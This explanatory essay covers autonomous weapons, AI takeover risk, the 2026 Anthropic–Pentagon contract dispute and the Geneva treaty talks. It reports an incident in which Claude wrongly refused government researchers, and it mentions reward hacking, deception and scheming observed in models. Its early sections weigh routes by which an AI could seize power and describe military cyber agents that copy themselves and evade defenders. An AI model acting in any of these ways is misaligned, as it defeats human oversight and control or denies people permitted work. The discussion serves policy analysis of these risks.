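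In a 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger had given a more general reason to expect an AI to arm itself. An AI whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips would both fail if a rival AI destroyed them or a government switched them off. Military power would help either one defeat such opponents, deter them or negotiate better terms. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that even a benevolent AI might become a dangerous military one, and that the strength of its tendency to arm itself would depend on how many rivals it had and how fast it was improving compared with them. They also expected this tendency to merge with national defence, because a superintelligence developed for an army might improve faster but have distorted values.

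If they are right, a weapons treaty would not bind the AI, which could design its own weapons. The treaty could at most ensure that there was no existing arsenal for the AI to use.

Amodei is sceptical of arguments of this type. He thinks people who do not build AI every day greatly overestimate how well they can predict its behaviour from first principles, and that the usual argument for power-seeking wrongly assumes an AI with a single narrow goal. In his account, models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text. This weakens Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that nearly any AI would seek military power, though Amodei adds that one of those characters might simply enjoy power. He considers misalignment a real risk but not inevitable.

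A human coup can also lead to an AI takeover. Someone who seizes power with machines has to trust them completely, because he has got rid of the soldiers who could have kept them in check. Forethought points out that if the machines only pretended to share his aims, his coup might succeed only until they took power themselves. Limits on replacing soldiers would thus protect against both, which is the best reason for someone who cares only about superintelligence to care about autonomous weapons.

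### What closing one route would achieve

Lucas Pfeifer made the boldest version of this case on LessWrong, where he proposed that everyone agree the first step towards AI alignment is to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill people. The post received more downvotes than upvotes. In the discussion, its defenders compared weapons to the sword-arm of a rogue AI and argued that people could more easily regain control of an AI that had no weapons.

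The main objection was that killer robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover. An AI could instead hire mercenaries or pay a laboratory to make a pathogen. Amodei also wrote that AI could manipulate or pay people to act for it in the physical world, and Bogosian had made a similar argument in 2017. An AI that did use the weapons would still have to break into them, coordinate them and keep them supplied. The objector also argued that a ban would not solve any part of alignment, and thought better computer security or tighter control of laboratories might be just as useful.

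The defenders answered that the other routes require human help. Few of those able to make a pathogen that could end humanity would want to, and mercenaries would have to attack their own communities on a machine's orders. The more human help an AI needs, the more likely someone is to notice. One reader objected that outrage on social media already leads people to riot in their own cities. But unlike a riot, taking over a country requires a plan and months of directing thousands of people, some of whom would reveal it.

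Whether a ban would help depends on whether robot armies are the easiest route to power. Suppose an AI needs 60 points of ability to take power with an existing robot army, 80 with a pathogen and 90 by persuading and paying people, and that the best systems improve by 10 points a year. Without robot armies, AI would become able to take power two years later, when the best systems reach 80 points instead of 60. If robot armies needed 85 points, removing them would cause no delay, because the pathogen would still be the easier route.

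These numbers are invented, but the example shows where people disagree. Anyone who expects AI to go from harmless to vastly superhuman within weeks will see little value in a ban, since such a system would pass every threshold almost at once. People who expect slower progress can hope for a real delay, but the ban would still do little against misaligned AI unless researchers used that time to work out how to keep AI under control.

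The blog post *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour of banning remote controlled weapons* considers an AI that is fast and excellent at coding and hacking, for which weapons might be the easiest route to power. Its author thinks such an AI is possible but not very likely. The author's first priority would be to outlaw or strongly limit both autonomous and remote-controlled weapons. Limiting remote-controlled weapons makes sense because a hacker who takes over a remotely flown drone becomes its pilot, and an AI can fly many at once. A treaty that requires a human pilot but lets armies keep millions of remotely flown drones would leave this route open, and secure radio links would help more than a human in the loop.

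The objection is weaker for a human dictator. He usually wants a living population to rule, so a pathogen is no use to him. If he pays people to fight, he still needs their consent, which he would not need from a robot army. He could come to power through propaganda or by corrupting elections, but he would then depend on police and soldiers to stay there, and many regimes have fallen when their soldiers would no longer shoot.

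### Agents without bodies

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argued that a robot out of control soon runs short of fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue weapon resembles an industrial accident. A military program that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own has no such limits. It could copy itself to computers around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy to be sure they had stopped it.

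The June 2025 paper gave two reasons why states would build such agents anyway. Threatening to cut off an enemy's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. A small country that could not afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government. Both uses require software designed from the start to attack services civilians depend on. According to the paper, no fully autonomous agent was known to be in use at the time, but AI tools could already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, and the main difficulty was combining them reliably. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence that AI agents can act beyond their remit with no hardware of their own.

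Dubber and Lazar answered the possible objection that autonomous systems are too fragile for real operations by arguing that a network is a simpler environment than a battlefield, because every message follows a known format. They added that two crude computer worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. They also argued that defenders might not notice an AI model copying itself, even though such models are very large, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-protected organisations without prompt detection. Dubber and Lazar admitted that running one model across many scattered computers would be slow, but they saw this as an engineering problem that a wealthy state could solve within a few years.

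They were pessimistic about a ban, because states cannot show each other their cyberweapons without making them useless, and leaked code spreads more easily than uranium. They recommended keeping the tools away from proxy groups, developing defences that can detect and disable rogue agents, and equipping power and water systems for manual operation.

Their comparison between robots and software is not entirely fair because it sets one robot against thousands of copies of a program. A million drones that other robots refuel and repair would not run down so quickly. Wrecking infrastructure is also different from ruling. An agent that shut down power grids could kill many people and still be unable to govern the survivors, while a robot army could occupy a capital. Their argument is strongest about what people should worry about first, since software that attacks networks needs no factories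 and no superintelligence.

### Do weapons and frontier models fail in the same way?

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) takes a list of faults that alignment researchers study in advanced AI and applies it to autonomous weapons. If both technologies go wrong for the same technical reasons, research on one would help the other, and the argument that work on weapons distracts from AI existential risk would be much weaker.

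Reward hacking, also known as proxy gaming, means scoring well on a measure at the expense of its purpose. Colijn and Podar imagined a weapon that must reduce the enemy's presence, measured by the gunshots its sensors detect. It begins to attack building sites and fireworks because they are loud too. Suppose that the sensors pick up 100 loud noises a day, of which 20 are gunfire, and that the system earns a point for each source it silences. It would earn 20 points by attacking only gunmen and 100 by attacking every source, so training pushes it to attack civilians as well.

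Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The system learns a goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training, then keeps pursuing it in new conditions where it produces the wrong behaviour. In Colijn and Podar's example, a surveillance drone that should track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. It might have learned to follow groups of trucks, which would work in training if every group of trucks in the data belonged to the enemy.

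Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Colijn and Podar do not name any deployed weapon that has failed this way. Whether a deployed weapon could fail this way depends on how its makers built it.

| Type of weapon | How it selects targets | Do the two faults apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | A pressure fuse | No, since it learns nothing |
| Ship's anti-missile gun or radar-seeking munition | Mainly rules and stored signatures that engineers wrote | Hardly, though the rules can be wrong |
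| Drone that recognises vehicles in camera images | Usually a classifier trained on labelled pictures | Only a relative of goal misgeneralisation |
| System that learns tactics by trial and error | Reinforcement learning, in which it repeats what earns reward | Yes, both |

Most autonomous weapons that armies have used for decades belong in the first two rows. The third row has grown with the war in Ukraine. A classifier can learn a false shortcut, such as treating muddy ground as a sign of a tank, and Colijn and Podar rightly warn that its accuracy falls when uniforms or terrain change. But it only labels pictures and does not look for new ways to earn a reward. The fourth row consists mostly of experiments, as far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell. In 2020, for example, a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights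 organised by the Pentagon's research agency. Armies and manufacturers disclose so little about their training methods that outsiders cannot rule out that some weapons already in service were trained this way.

The most alarming fault of autonomous weapons is the "stop button problem", in which a weapon ignores an order to return because obeying would interfere with its mission. To do this, the weapon needs some representation of its mission and of the order as an obstacle to it. A drone that only matches camera images to a list of vehicles has neither. If it fails to return, a jammed radio is a much more likely explanation.

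Developers do train general-purpose models with reinforcement learning, and Amodei lists deception, scheming and cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours that researchers have seen in them. An army that lets such a model plan attacks or coordinate a swarm also acquires these faults, even if each drone runs on simple software. The two fields therefore overlap heavily for the weapons that Amodei and Forethought fear, though only slightly for those that most armies own.

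Research that fixed these faults would not remove the danger of a coup, and might increase it. Robots that do not reliably carry out orders are a poor means of seizing power. Once engineers can make machines do exactly what their owner intends, a would-be dictator can rely on his army completely. Whether that is safe depends on whose orders the machines follow, which alignment researchers cannot settle alone.

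## 2026: AI companies and the Pentagon dispute limits on autonomous weapons

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a contract dispute over who decides what a military AI may do. The department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal work, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it could.

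### What each side demanded

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

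In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to all suppliers. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

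The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the disputed terms on military users and could not see what they asked Claude to do.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should have the final say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted a part in approving operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, she quoted a clause the company had offered, disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Both accounts may be true, because a supplier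 may think it is being flexible when it offers exceptions by telephone, while a commander under attack would see this as having to ask a company for permission.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic said the last contract language it received had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

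### Reliability, oversight or principle?

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. On fully autonomous weapons, he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

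He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not call them wrong in themselves. He offered to help the Pentagon make the AI behind them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. In its legal complaint, excerpted on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), Anthropic added that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic did argue from principle in the court record, saying that giving up its usage limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded" and contradict its values. But that sentence covers both limits together. A company can also refuse on principle to sell a product for a job the product cannot do safely, and still sell it for that job once it can.

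Anthropic therefore said it limited weapons use because AI was not yet reliable enough and oversight was missing. This is mainly an argument about product safety. Amodei's statement does not mention human extinction or AI escaping control, and he used "existential" only to describe the importance of defending democracies with AI. The oversight argument is closer to existential risk, because in his January essay he had feared that drone armies would reduce the number of people who must consent to the use of force to too few.

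The difference matters because the two reasons would stop applying at different times. Better engineering could make the weapons reliable within a few years, and someone planning a coup would need reliable weapons. If Anthropic dropped its limit as soon as Claude passed the tests, it would do so just as the danger of a coup became serious. A limit based on oversight would stay in place until someone had built the guardrails.

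### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws.

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government later stopped relying on the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this, since Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "I think we are very close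 here".

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
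| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two courts ruled differently largely because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if nobody at the company intervened afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

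Lin gave the incident much less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Still, the majority's worry has some basis. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests cannot be certain that it will never refuse a legitimate one, and a wrong refusal in battle could get people killed. Amodei had also raised concerns about reliability, but in support of the opposite position, when he warned that an unreliable model could put soldiers and civilians at risk.

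Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had overturned similar rulings before. The broader measures remain blocked, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts.

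Michael defended the exclusion on television that day, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those prohibitions would be much broader than Amodei's two exceptions, and Amodei had named operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude.

### What the dispute cost in goodwill

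In 2020 Aguirre dismissed the argument that work on autonomous weapons antagonises the American government and so reduces its advocates' influence on other matters. The dispute with Anthropic is the best test of that argument so far. It antagonised officials, and Hegseth blamed the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

Whether advocacy caused the damage depends on which court is right. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for its public statements about AI safety, and people who speak out about autonomous weapons or AI existential risk have reason to expect the same. In the appeals court's view, the cause was a refusal to sign. Its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus. On that reading, a group that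 campaigns for a treaty risks much less because it has no contract to refuse.

The dispute did not damage all of Anthropic's relations with the government. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials had constructive talks about Mythos, a new Anthropic model good at finding security flaws in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Aguirre's point that a government is not a single body holds up fairly well here, even though the president had given every agency the same order. Officials put their anger aside when they needed Anthropic's product, but a small non-profit could not count on the same treatment.

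The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and 149 former judges. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or fair procurement, so they may not support limits on weapons, let alone on superintelligence.

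Warnings about advanced AI can also be used against the company that issues them. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat such models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The argument is appealing because a general may reasonably hesitate to depend on technology that its maker calls dangerous. In this case, talk of catastrophic risk made it a little harder to defend a limit on autonomous weapons.

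### OpenAI, Google and their staff

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his judgement needs independent support. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. His January memorandum applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic, so new contracts with either should allow any lawful use. The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both its classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

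Some Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic. More than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for similar limits on the military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). In March, employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

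One company's refusal achieves little if the customer can buy from another. Suppose the Pentagon has four possible suppliers and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing to power autonomous weapons, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is about 6 percent. But real decisions aren't independent, because companies watch one another. A common refusal becomes more likely if staff demand the same limits at every company, and less likely if the government punishes the first company to refuse in order to deter the rest.

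### What "any lawful use" allows

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the limits to law and government policy. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service emphasizes in its primer that the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. They must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them.

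The "appropriate" level of human judgement can differ from one weapon to another. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and no one has to approve each attack. The use that Anthropic refused could therefore be lawful if the weapon passed its reviews.

The directive is also easier to change than a law because the Pentagon can rewrite it itself. In January 2026, the new AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board meets monthly. The board appears to have the power to waive the directive's reviews, though it may not use it.

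This gives a supplier a reason to want its own clause, since otherwise its customer can change the limit. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, took the opposite view, arguing that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a president who sets bad limits but not the head of a company, who may change his own rules whenever he likes.

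### The school in Minab

In February 2026 a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and reports have since linked the strike to AI targeting software. The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran war but said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If humans made the final decision at Minab, the software was decision support, and the strike falls outside every definition of an autonomous weapon that states have discussed in Geneva.

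A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied, whatever part the software played. Software of this kind can fail even when a person orders the attack. It might rely on an old record that lists a school as a military building, rank a target highly without showing how weak the evidence is, or propose targets faster than officers can check them.

Anthropic's limit has the same gap. It covered systems that take humans out of the loop entirely, and Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supported. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A company can therefore insist on its limit for autonomous weapons and still supply software for the stage at which people choose targets, though the report does not show that Claude had anything to do with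 Minab.

Rules that could prevent such a strike would differ from a weapons ban. They might require officers to confirm what a building is used for shortly before an attack, cap the number of targets each officer approves in a shift, or make armies keep records that investigators can examine. Public argument about fully autonomous weapons could therefore draw attention away from the software that armies already use. This would be a narrower kind of distraction, and it would not involve people who worry about superintelligence.

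### Commercial developers and military customers

The dispute also tests two predictions from the 2020 debate about whether governing weapons is practice for governing AGI. The predictions were that powerful AI might come from commercial companies and that armed forces would get involved anyway.

The first has held up for the most capable systems so far, though nobody can yet say who will build AGI. Hegseth said his department was tapping into "America's commercial genius". The second has held up too. Claude was already running on classified networks before the dispute, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

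The government's influence over Anthropic came mainly from its ability to drive away other customers, since its own agreement with the company was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much, because military contractors and other customers would leave too. The Justice Department later told the court that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement and would let contractors use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic survived the sanctions and sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

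In 2020 Aguirre accepted that weapons would be a less relevant precedent if companies developed AGI and armies played only a minor part. By 2026 companies were building the models and the armed forces were disputing the terms of use with them. The same officials handled both limits on autonomous weapons and access to the most advanced AI, so experience with one is more useful for the other than Aguirre's critics expected.

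The precedent is discouraging because a government that rejects a supplier's written limit, even one it says it has no plan to cross, may resist outside limits on AGI even more strongly. But the Pentagon was asked to accept a restriction that would not bind China. A treaty would bind both countries, which is the main reason armies agree to treaties.

### The pledge that disappeared the same week

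Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous AI, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The new version dropped a pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

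Someone who fears losing control of AI would probably consider this more important than a clause about weapons. Yet the week's biggest story about Anthropic was about a company risking its business for safety. If that story drew scrutiny away from the other, autonomous weapons did distract from existential risk, at least for a few days.

The timing alone cannot show whether the dispute influenced Anthropic's policy. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum at the end of a meeting on the day the policy took effect, so Anthropic did not rewrite the policy in response to it. But the negotiations had been going on since autumn and could have influenced the policy or its date.

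Counting articles would help show whether the dispute displaced coverage of the policy change only if the count were compared with coverage of an earlier revision of similar importance in a quiet week. A president's threat against a company will get more coverage than a change to its internal rules in any week. Suppose a newspaper ran 40 stories on the dispute and two on the policy change. If it had also run two on the earlier revision, the dispute displaced nothing. If it had run ten, the dispute may have displaced eight. The newsletter Transformer also covered the loss of the pledge, under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. The dispute may even have drawn reporters to Anthropic's safety rules who would never have read them otherwise.

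The evidence is firmer that the dispute took up the time of Anthropic's leaders. Amodei, the company's head, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael over two contract terms from 4 December to 4 March. He might otherwise have spent some of that time on the safety policy, but he might equally have spent it on sales or the next model.

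## The Geneva treaty talks as a test, 2014 to 2026

Anthropic's contract terms could restrain only one supplier. Binding rival armies requires a treaty, and states have been discussing one for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2020, Aguirre argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI, and these talks are the closest thing to that practice. In November 2026 they reached a conference where most governments hoped to begin negotiating a treaty.

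### From expert meetings to agreed elements

The members of the CCW began with informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017) and required it to adopt its reports by consensus.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, among them that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles created no new obligations. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, complained in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that Russia and the United States objected even to naming human control as a critical issue. Earlier drafts of that year's report had suggested legal, technological and military subjects for the group to study next, but Reaching Critical Will found that this guidance was missing from a later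 version.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first big chance to begin treaty negotiations. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021), states agreed only to continue their discussions. Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition. The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). Two years later, states gave the experts the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

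The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting where the chair presented the resulting elements. The elements characterize autonomous weapons and affirm that the laws of war apply to them. They also call for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks, and ways to hold people accountable.

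Consensus required major concessions. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Such a check could distinguish real control from an officer just pressing "confirm", which critics of human approval had raised as a problem in 2020.

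### How one state can block a text

The CCW has 128 members, and they adopt a decision only if none of them objects, so even a widely acceptable text is hard to pass. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be about 28 percent. Real objections are not independent, and in Geneva they came mainly from a few military powers, but the calculation shows why the support of a hundred countries has so little effect there.

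The rule also affects how states bargain. A government that badly wants an agreement will keep weakening the text to reach one with governments that are content with existing law and can wait. Russia was one of those that could wait. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

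Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened their rules on mines in 1996. Their only protocol since then, from 2003, mostly deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.

Many governments still prefer the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. South Africa wanted treaty negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere. South Korea and India also feared that rival sets of rules would emerge.

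### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026, a month before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China. The committee decides by majority, so no state could veto the resolution, but the resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate.

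The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and stopped almost at once. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society organisations join the debate, which prevented states from adopting an agenda. Much of the week's bargaining then took place in private.

States considered two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to conclude a binding treaty within a year. A less ambitious proposal, which a clear majority supported, would have given states until 2028. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and wants binding rules, followed what happened to the less ambitious proposal. The table is based on his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

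| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
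| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also opposed binding rules but used different tactics. According to RBC-Ukraine, which relays the Guardian's reporting, diplomats accused the Russians of deliberately dragging out the talks and said the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. In September the American delegate had asked for several years of further work, with more sessions and technical subgroups. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the military powers that opposed the treaty proposals.

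Countries other than these three may also have resisted. RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also says that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were ready to. Both may be true of a country like France, whose delegate said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate but was willing to work towards any mandate that had consensus.

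The final decision gives the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to A News, the group will develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The decision therefore leaves open whether the rules will be binding or prohibit any weapon. Because the group works by consensus, any member could block a binding protocol again in 2028.

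States chose the verb "elaborate" in 2021 and still use it, but its object has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument". That change is a reasonable indication of how far the talks have progressed in five years.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". FLI's Max Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. These people mostly agree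 on what happened but compare it with different things. The decision is a small advance on 2021 but falls far short of the treaty Guterres wanted.

### Which predictions came true?

If Aguirre was right, the talks should by now have produced shared definitions, diplomats with relevant experience, and a precedent of rival powers accepting limits. His critics expected a treaty effort to fail, use up goodwill, or damage the credibility campaigners would need when they turned to AGI.

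The definition is the strongest evidence for the rehearsal argument. The United States, Russia and China all accepted a common characterization of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". It also survived November's disputes over verbs and legal form. But the three governments accepted it in a text that imposes no obligations on them. Once a prohibition depends on the definition, a government that owns a borderline weapon will have a reason to reopen it.

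The talks have also trained diplomats, and the group's chair counted the understanding they had built among its main achievements. They know most about how the laws of war apply to a weapon that picks its own targets. Some of their skills, such as finding wording that lawyers, engineers and generals can all accept, would carry over to talks on AGI, but there is little sign so far that governments are using them there. For example, the US treasury secretary was the official who described the American and Chinese leaders' discussion of military AI in November.

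Aguirre's critics have the stronger argument on precedent, because the talks have produced no binding limits. The United States and Russia, usually rivals, both worked to keep their freedom of action. China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, but in November it was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Antena 3. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's policy to the Straits Times as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

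The use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East fits Bogosian's prediction that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. But Russia and the United States were already resisting an agreement in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the weapons' proven usefulness cannot be the only reason for their resistance.

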